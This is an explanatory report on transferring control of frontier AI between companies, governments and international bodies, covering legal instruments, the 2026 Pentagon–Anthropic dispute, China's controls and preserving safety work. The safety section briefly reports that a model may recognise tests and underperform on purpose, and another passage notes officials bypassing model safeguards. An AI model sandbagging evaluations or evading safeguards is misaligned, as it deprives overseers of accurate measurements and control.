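# Handoffs of control over frontier AI between companies, states and international bodies

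## What control of frontier AI consists of and who holds it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do that work. A handoff transfers some or all control of frontier AI from companies to another kind of actor, such as a government, or from a government to an organisation run by several states. Some plans for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI rely on one or more handoffs. Nobody has completed a handoff, but during 2026 the United States government began deciding, at times, who could use particular models, which the companies had previously decided.

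A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights over months until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Developers need compute both to train models and to serve users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. By the end of that year OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for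 some 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

Most of the plans concern a later stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a paper from the research group Forethought, defines AGI as an AI system, made up of one or more models, that can match the best human performers in practically every kind of economically valuable mental work. Other writers require only the level of an ordinary worker, so two people can agree on what AI systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

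### The six parts of control

Control over frontier AI has six parts, which different parties can hold: the weights, the compute, the technical know-how, the staff, the authority to decide on training and release, and the ownership with its income. In a handoff, the giver loses some of these parts by transferring them but still has others after the recipient gets them.

A company that sends a model's weights to a government still has them, because weights are a computer file. It can promise to delete its own copy, but an outsider will struggle to confirm that no other copy exists. Taking weights back is harder still, because the receiver can copy them too. Publication cannot be undone, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have posted the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Theft cannot be undone either. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in *Domestic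 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company at that time had security likely to stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders, let alone a hostile state.

Like weights, know-how can be passed on without the original holder losing it. It covers training methods, code, choices of data and knowledge of which experiments failed. Some of it is in documents, which are as easy to copy as weights, and the rest is in people's heads, where it can't be erased on request. Over time it may matter more than the weights, because a model falls behind within months and a team with the know-how can build the next one. A company could therefore hand over all its files and still return to the frontier before long, if it kept its people and obtained chips.

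Staff cannot be copied, and in a free country they move only if they want to. When a government buys or seizes a company, the researchers can resign and take their knowledge elsewhere. A government can shut staff out more easily. In June 2026, a government order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

Compute is different because it is physical. A chip that is busy with one organisation's training run is not available for another's, so whoever hands over compute loses the use of it, and outsiders have a better chance of seeing the change. Moving a data centre is impractical, but users reach it over a network, so the owner can quickly switch access from one customer to another and back. Belfield describes chip designs that would strengthen control over compute. One kind of chip would stop working unless it kept receiving a signed certificate from another party.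 Another would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which would give each of them a veto. In 2024 these were research proposals. They also assume that progress keeps depending on enormous quantities of chips, and Belfield concedes that large gains from better algorithms would weaken the whole approach.

Authority is the power to decide whether to start a training run, whether to release the resulting model, and to whom. A contract, statute or official letter can transfer it, or return it, without anything physical changing hands. It is also easy to divide, so one party can run a project from day to day while another holds a veto over release. Authority lasts only as long as its holder can enforce it against whoever has the weights and the chips.

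Ownership, finally, means holding shares and a claim on profits. Sellers can recover what they sold only by buying it back or through a law. Ownership differs from control, though people often treat them as the same. A government with a small non-voting stake would collect dividends without deciding anything, while the government that gave Anthropic an order in June did so without using any rights as a shareholder.

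### Why some plans need the actor in charge to change

These plans aim for a safe endpoint, a situation in which no one can cause a catastrophe by racing to build advanced AI, misusing it or losing control of it. Getting to AGI first is not a safe endpoint, because a careless competitor may build it six months later.

Belfield compares three kinds of project that might build advanced AI: a private one, a national one, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He ranks them on seven properties. The private project ranks last on legitimacy, security and safety. It lacks legitimacy because a company would be making decisions for all of humanity without anyone's consent. It ranks first only on feasibility, because it already exists. The national project is the most secure, because a state can impose strict physical, personnel and computer security. But it ranks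 worst on three risks: other states may see it as a threat and race against it, they may threaten conflict, and the government in charge may use the technology against its own country's democracy. The allied partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties but last on feasibility.

Barnett and Scher find a similar pattern in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which rates four scenarios by risk. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects human extinction if AI development continues on its present course. They rate the risk that malicious outsiders will misuse AI as high under light regulation of private companies and low under an American national project. The national project raises the risk of war from middling to high, and the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime also rises to high. The risk of losing control of the AI is high in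 both scenarios. They also doubt that the company-led arrangement can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic weight.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and in both works the authors' preferred option comes out best on most counts. Still, both works conclude that moving control from companies to one state improves security but makes the world outside that state more dangerous. This suggests that a national project would be a bad point at which to end a sequence of handoffs.

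The world may not be able to start with an international body, because none exists that could build or run frontier AI, and Belfield notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish. His feasibility ranking is the exact reverse of his rankings on legitimacy and safety, which is the best short explanation of why people propose handoffs. A handoff would start with whoever can act now and move control towards whoever ought to have it.

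A sequence of this sort has up to three handoffs:

- company to state, in which a government takes over some or all of the six parts;
- state to consortium, in which that government shares them with allies through a body that they own or direct jointly;
- consortium to one that includes rivals, in which the allies admit states such as China, or reach binding terms with them.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and then, at some point, to use them. That would take authority over training, which is one part of control, from companies and place it under an international agreement, without requiring a national project first. Skipping the national stage avoids the period that is the most provocative in both rankings, but it also gives up the protection that a state's security services could offer while the new arrangement is being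 established.

Plans can also merge steps. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a project that is international from the beginning, but in which the United States makes the day-to-day decisions and other members have real influence over only a few. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, argues in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on building AGI and some check on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. The check is included because a monopoly could end the race and still leave one government with overwhelming power over everyone else. That outcome would meet the definition of a safe endpoint given above, which is a weakness of the definition.

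Some plans don't require control to change hands. Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which rival states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and each project could stay with whoever runs it now.

### Who holds each part in December 2026

The best figures are for compute, though they describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or any computing power rented abroad.

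OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so Google both competes with Anthropic and rents hardware to it. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind was using 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. All five estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI also estimates that these five together probably used less than half of the world's supply, so a handoff that covered only them would probably leave out most of the chips.

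In America and China, the developers themselves hold the weights and know-how and employ the staff. Authority over release changed more in 2026 than any other part of control.

The clearest example of a company using that authority came on 7 April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in that software. The partners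 got access through an online service and did not receive the model's weights. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company admitted about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

A private firm decided on its own who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools in existence. Its announcement also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term, which would be a small handoff of control.

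A US export-control order on 12 June showed the limits of Anthropic's authority over its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which was on general sale, and from its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for every customer. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Meanwhile, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, but objected to making any such process permanent.

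How much authority has moved to the government is disputed. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told the broadcaster that the White House does not approve companies' releases. The White House accord of September leaves companies to police themselves, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), and by October Anthropic was again setting its own terms, with three tiers of access for security professionals. The government has shown that it can take control of release decisions for a few weeks, but it has not kept that control.

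Of the six parts of control, ownership has moved least. Private shareholders and parent companies own the American developers. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a 5 per cent public stake in each leading company. No international body holds any of the six, and the diplomatic initiatives of autumn 2026 have produced declarations but have not put any developer under international ownership.

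| Part of control | When someone hands it over | Companies' hold, December 2026 | Governments' hold, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The giver can keep a copy, and nobody can reliably recall one | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers, each for its own models; anyone at all for published models | No general possession; the US has restricted who may use certain models |
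| Compute | The giver loses the use of it; an owner can withdraw access | Five American companies own over 70%, Chinese companies just over 5% (end of 2025); OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Technical know-how | The giver still knows it | The developers' research teams, American and Chinese | Little, mostly from testing models |
| Staff | People move only if they choose to | The same developers | Can exclude people, as the US did with foreign employees in June 2026 |
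| Authority over training and release | Moves, divides and returns by contract or order | The developers, for most decisions | The US intervened in releases from June 2026; China regulates its own developers |
| Ownership and income | The giver loses it; recovery takes a purchase or a law | Private shareholders and parent companies | US stakes under discussion |

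## How a government can take control of an AI company

A government can usually control what a company does without buying or seizing it. American law offers milder instruments that leave the company in private hands and transfer one or two of the six parts of control at a time. The government's options, roughly from mildest to most severe, are voluntary accords, contract terms, shareholdings, exclusion from government business, export controls and secrecy rules, compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act, and expropriation. Officials used or threatened to use most of them during 2026.

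### Accords, contracts and shares

A voluntary accord is a set of public promises by companies, usually made because officials asked for them and sometimes because the companies fear a law. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Deadlines followed in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

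Promises of this kind transfer very little control to the government. Each company keeps all six parts of control, hires its own auditor and can walk away without breaking any law, although the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose public promises mislead consumers. The Biden administration collected similar promises from seven companies in July 2023. The December deadlines go further, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. It is unclear whether the auditors will find much or tell the government what they find.

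A government can gain some control over how a company's AI is used through a contract. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, instructed officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause the company still decides what to train and whom else to serve, but it gives up its say over the Pentagon's lawful uses of its AI.

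A contract can also give a government a working copy of a model that its maker can no longer control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national-security customers. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company could not see what officials typed, alter the model or shut it down. It could only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The company has to agree to such a contract, and if it refuses the terms, the government is left to find another supplier.

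A government that buys shares in a company gains part of its ownership and income, but it gains authority over the company only if the shares carry votes or special rights. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Washington had already promised, and did not ask for a seat on the board. Two months earlier it had allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel only after receiving a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over training runs or releases, which would give the government far more control than a large block of ordinary stock.

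Government shareholdings in AI companies have been under discussion in Washington since June 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the government hold 5 per cent of each leading company. Its stake in OpenAI would be worth about $40 billion at the price investors paid in the spring. Such stakes would also give the government a financial interest in the success of companies it is supposed to restrain. In December the idea was still only under discussion.

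Courts have done little to stop governments from acquiring shares by agreement. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal authority to take the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing. Two years later an appeals court threw out that ruling, because only AIG could bring the claim and AIG had accepted the deal.

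### Exclusion, export controls and compulsory orders

A government can press a company to accept its terms by excluding it from government business, which takes away only customers. Normally an agency must give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it, but two laws on "supply chain risk" let the Pentagon skip most of that process. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about attacks on military networks. It covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition that covers manipulation by any person. Both laws deal with what the government buys, and neither lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors from dealing with a blacklisted firm in their private business.

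Export controls let a government restrict a company's dealings with its other customers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence for transfers of sensitive software or technology to foreigners. Under a long-standing rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the June order against Anthropic could cover the company's own foreign staff. The order transferred authority over who could use a model, and for 18 days Anthropic had no such authority.

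The legal limits on this power are weak. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company has to find a constitutional objection or wait. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department gave the company no reason, even when it lifted the controls. One firm limit is that the export rules don't cover material that anyone can freely obtain, so they mostly don't apply to a company that has already published its weights.

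A secrecy order would mostly stop researchers from sharing their know-how, and would not give officials that know-how in usable form. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to publish or patent an invention if disclosure would harm national security. The Atomic Energy Act goes further and treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, and a general ban on publishing AI research would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

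The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest tool a president can use without new legislation. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Applied to a frontier developer, it could give the government priority access to compute and some authority over how the models are used. In 2023, the Biden administration used a different part of the Act, a power to survey industry, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

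Nobody has settled whether the Act could force a company to supply a model on terms that it offers to no one. The Commerce Department's regulations let a firm reject an order for a product it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a version of its model without usage limits is a product it has never sold, and the government could answer that it is the same model under a different contract. The government's argument is easier to make when the limits exist only in the contract. If the company had to retrain the model to remove them, the order would amount to a demand for new work.

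### Seizure

A US president cannot take over a company without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion found that neither source gave him the power to issue the order. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

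Expropriation needs a statute and money to compensate the owners. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property that the government takes for public use, and courts generally measure it by what a willing buyer would pay. In funding rounds early in 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at about $850 billion. Together, these valuations exceed what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and they don't include Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much larger company. News of a seizure would also affect the companies' prices.

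Taking a company temporarily would cost less than taking it permanently, but the government might still have to pay for lost customers. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and returned it afterwards. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners were due payment for the customers they had lost as well as for the use of the building. Customers are a large part of an AI company's value, so this payment could be large.

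A statute could transfer the weights, the company's own compute, the documents, the authority and the ownership, but not the staff, and the people who work on safety might be among the first to resign. It would not automatically transfer the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI rent, so Congress would also have to take over the leases or keep the compute's owners willing to rent it out.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

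The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how several of these instruments work when a company refuses. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the military version were looser than the commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, and the Pentagon accepted them for a time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

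In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to deal with, so limiting Claude to "lawful use" would not prevent them. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

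Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

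Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the next day Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

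Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in late March, in a 43-page ruling that criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges conceded that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to the decision's text on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But they were more concerned about judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict than about a contained financial loss to one company.

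Litigation narrowed the boycott before any court ruled on the merits. Government lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic had no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. They also told Judge Lin that a contractor could use Claude for non-military work and, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). During the same months, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was deploying it, according to news reports.

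In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation violated section 3252. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Its central claim was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government backed away from that claim in court, because Anthropic had no access to the models once it had delivered them. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

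Her ruling did not affect the second designation. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic was "back on the right side", but the next day Michael posted that it was still designated a supply chain risk. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, attributed the contradiction to disagreement within the administration.

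The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the claim of retaliation and held that it was reasonable to treat Anthropic's refusal as a risk, because overly constrained models might shut down in the middle of an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at saboteurs and spies, but the majority held that the word did not require a bad motive, so a supplier's reasons were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk merely for being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*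 (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, emphasizes that passage.

The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and companies can train a model to refuse requests that a contract permits. But Anthropic had not built the two disputed limits into Claude Gov in any way it could enforce, and it probably would not have known if the military had broken them. Unexpected shutdown is a risk with AI models in general, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

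On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The 25 September decision was therefore still the D.C. Circuit's latest, and the designation under the 2018 Act still stood.

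The Pentagon had carried out its threat. It had used Claude to analyse intelligence data through a system called Maven. By early October it had switched to other companies' models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's reporting.

This failed as an attempt to take control of a company. Anthropic handed over none of the six parts of control, and the government lost the use of a model that Hegseth had praised to Amodei in person for its "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors. When there are several suppliers at the frontier, a government can usually find one that will agree to its terms, so it has less need for compulsion and can easily avoid any one company's safety conditions. The threat to use the Defense Production Act would have mattered more if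 Anthropic had been the only supplier. No court has had to decide whether it would have worked.

### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng foresaw much of this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. He assumed that AI would become so important to national security that Washington would feel compelled to control it. He expected officials to adopt many limited measures, one after another, as their worries grew. Together these would satisfy nearly all of the government's security concerns, and outright nationalization would remain a last resort. Companies would stay private, but it would become hard to distinguish regulating them from running them. Many people who shared Cheng's premise imagined a new Manhattan Project, with the leading laboratories merged under federal command. Cheng thought this legally, politically and practically unlikely because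 the industry was too big, too widely owned and too entangled with the rest of the economy.

By December 2026 the government had used contract terms, blacklisting, export controls and a voluntary accord, and it had persuaded OpenAI to limit a model to customers that the administration approved. Nobody had proposed a serious bill to buy or seize a developer. This is close to the pattern Cheng described, but he was less right about the trend, because control has not grown steadily. The Commerce Department gave up its control of Anthropic's models after 18 days, a judge struck down half of the blacklisting, and the September accord is less demanding of companies than the June orders were. Rivalry between departments was part of the cause. Cheng wrote as though the government would pursue one policy, but in September the commerce secretary trusted Anthropic and the Pentagon did not.

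The claim that soft nationalization is happening is also almost impossible to disprove if any increase in government influence counts. A sharper test is whether officials can make a company do something it has refused to do and keep it doing so. The June order met this test for less than three weeks, and the February ultimatum never met it.

### The arguments for and against state ownership

One argument for full nationalization is that decisions about frontier AI affect everyone, but the public cannot vote company directors out. The Pentagon's supporters made a version of this argument without wanting state ownership. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If a private veto is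 wrong in war, it is hard to see why a company should have one over whether to build a machine that outperforms every human expert.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued on democratic grounds in *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023) that the government should fund and develop its own AI models, open to public scrutiny, so that corporate profit would not be the only influence on the technology. This public competitor would leave control of existing companies unchanged. A government could start one without compensating anybody, which avoids the largest legal obstacle to a takeover. But it would not stop a race, because it would add a developer without removing any.

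Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would have to lead the final stages of AI development. He argued that no start-up could protect the model weights from foreign intelligence services or be trusted alone with the military power they would bring. Belfield likewise ranks a national project as the most secure option.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has long opposed this line of thought. He warned in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that sweeping controls meant to prevent a catastrophe could create new dangers, because enforcing them would require a powerful and intrusive authority. He prefers flexible standards, existing law and continued competition. Opponents of nationalization also argue that state monopolies innovate slowly and that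 good researchers will leave.

The Anthropic dispute supports both sides of the debate over nationalization. A private company that no voter had chosen tried to limit the military's use of a technology the military depended on. But the company was defending limits on surveillance of those voters, and a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against it for speaking out. If the government had owned every frontier developer, no supplier could have refused or sued. Security is therefore the better argument for nationalization, and accountability is a good argument only where courts and legislatures can check the executive in charge. A national project would also affect the chances of later agreements with other countries.

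### How the Chinese state controls its AI companies

The Chinese state controls the release of AI models without owning much of the companies that make them. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can therefore hold back a model before its release, whereas the US government had to improvise to do so.

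A state can gain influence inside a company with a very small stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Communist Party also has committees inside large private firms. These arrangements give the state some authority for almost no money, much as the American golden share in US Steel did. A company that depends on official goodwill for licences is in a poor position to refuse them.

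The Chinese state also influences companies' staff and compute. The *Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away what they knew. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told the biggest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That decision reduced the companies' computing power in the short run but served the state's aim of building up domestic chipmakers.

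Export controls are the newest of these methods. China used them against a software company in 2020 by adding recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and exporters of open-source models would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter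 ChinaTalk.

The American order of June cut foreigners off from using two models, though the weights had not left Anthropic's control. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models over the internet but would control the transfer of the technology itself. Its exemption for public material leaves a large gap, since Chinese developers publish many of their best weights. To close that gap, the ministry would have to act before a company published, and the registration system for public AI services already gives the state a way to do so.

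## Keeping safety work intact when a government takes over

A government that takes control of a frontier developer also takes on the work of keeping its models safe. Five things would have to survive the change: the staff who trained the models, the tests for dangerous abilities, the systems that monitor models in use, the written rules for how a model should behave, and the agreed conditions for stopping. All but the staff exist at least partly as text or code, which a company could hand over in a day. But the files lose much of their value without people who know how to use them.

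A test suite is a collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Officials could run one as soon as they had the files, but a reassuring score would be harder to interpret. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model may be able to tell a test from real use and may underperform on purpose. The staff who wrote the tests have the best idea of which ones a model has learned to recognise and are best placed to write new ones. The people who run monitoring software learn over months which alarms are usually false and what the software misses, and they seldom write all of it down.

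The written rules for a model's behaviour are easy to copy and change. But a model follows them largely because its developer trained it to, so if a new owner rewrote them, the model's behaviour might only partly change until someone retrained it.

Conditions for stopping are harder to hand over than they seem, because the versions companies had published in 2025 were inconsistent and vague. OpenAI promised to repeat its safety tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had doubled, while Anthropic set the figure at four times and Google DeepMind at six. A government that merged the three companies would have to choose one of these thresholds. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would make it act. In practice, the staff who interpret the conditions therefore decide when to stop, and they may not stay after a government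 takes over.

### Los Alamos after the war

The American atomic bomb programme shows how quickly experts can leave while nobody knows who will be in charge. The Army ran the programme during the Second World War and handed it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, at midnight on 31 December 1946. Congress had taken almost a year after Hiroshima to decide who would control it, and most of the loss of expertise occurred during that wait. The programme belonged to the state before and after the handoff, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a government buys or seizes a company.

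Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had 3,000 staff at its wartime peak. By October 1945 it was nearing a low of about 1,000, according to *Los Alamos*, a short history of the laboratory. All eight wartime division leaders, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, left between November 1945 and February 1946, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), which was written inside the laboratory in 1946 and 1947. The laboratory also had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men, many of them young scientists, whom the Army was about to discharge.

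Many staff would have left whatever the government did, because the war was over and their universities wanted them back. Uncertainty and bad management drove out others. One group wanted the laboratory abandoned and kept as a monument. Universities and companies offered higher salaries, but under wartime rules an Army officer had to approve the laboratory's pay rises, and it did not get a realistic pay scale until February 1946. The town's water pipes also froze that winter.

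Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Robert Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, slowed the loss of staff. Former staff returned as paid consultants, and 57 people from outside the laboratory attended six days of technical meetings in August 1946. The laboratory also stopped paying for the journey home of anyone who left after September, which forced undecided staff to choose whether to stay.

Meanwhile, Los Alamos was writing down what it knew, and in August 1946 it set up a division for its documents and technical histories, but this did not preserve everything. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, the Army concluded that the laboratory had lost, at least temporarily, the ability to keep the more complex of its two types of bomb ready for war. The Army relied instead on the simpler Hiroshima design, which wasted scarce uranium. Yet the laboratory supplied bombs of the complex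 type for tests at Bikini atoll that summer, and they worked almost exactly as earlier ones had. The remaining staff could still build a bomb for a planned occasion, but the teams that could assemble bombs at short notice had broken up.

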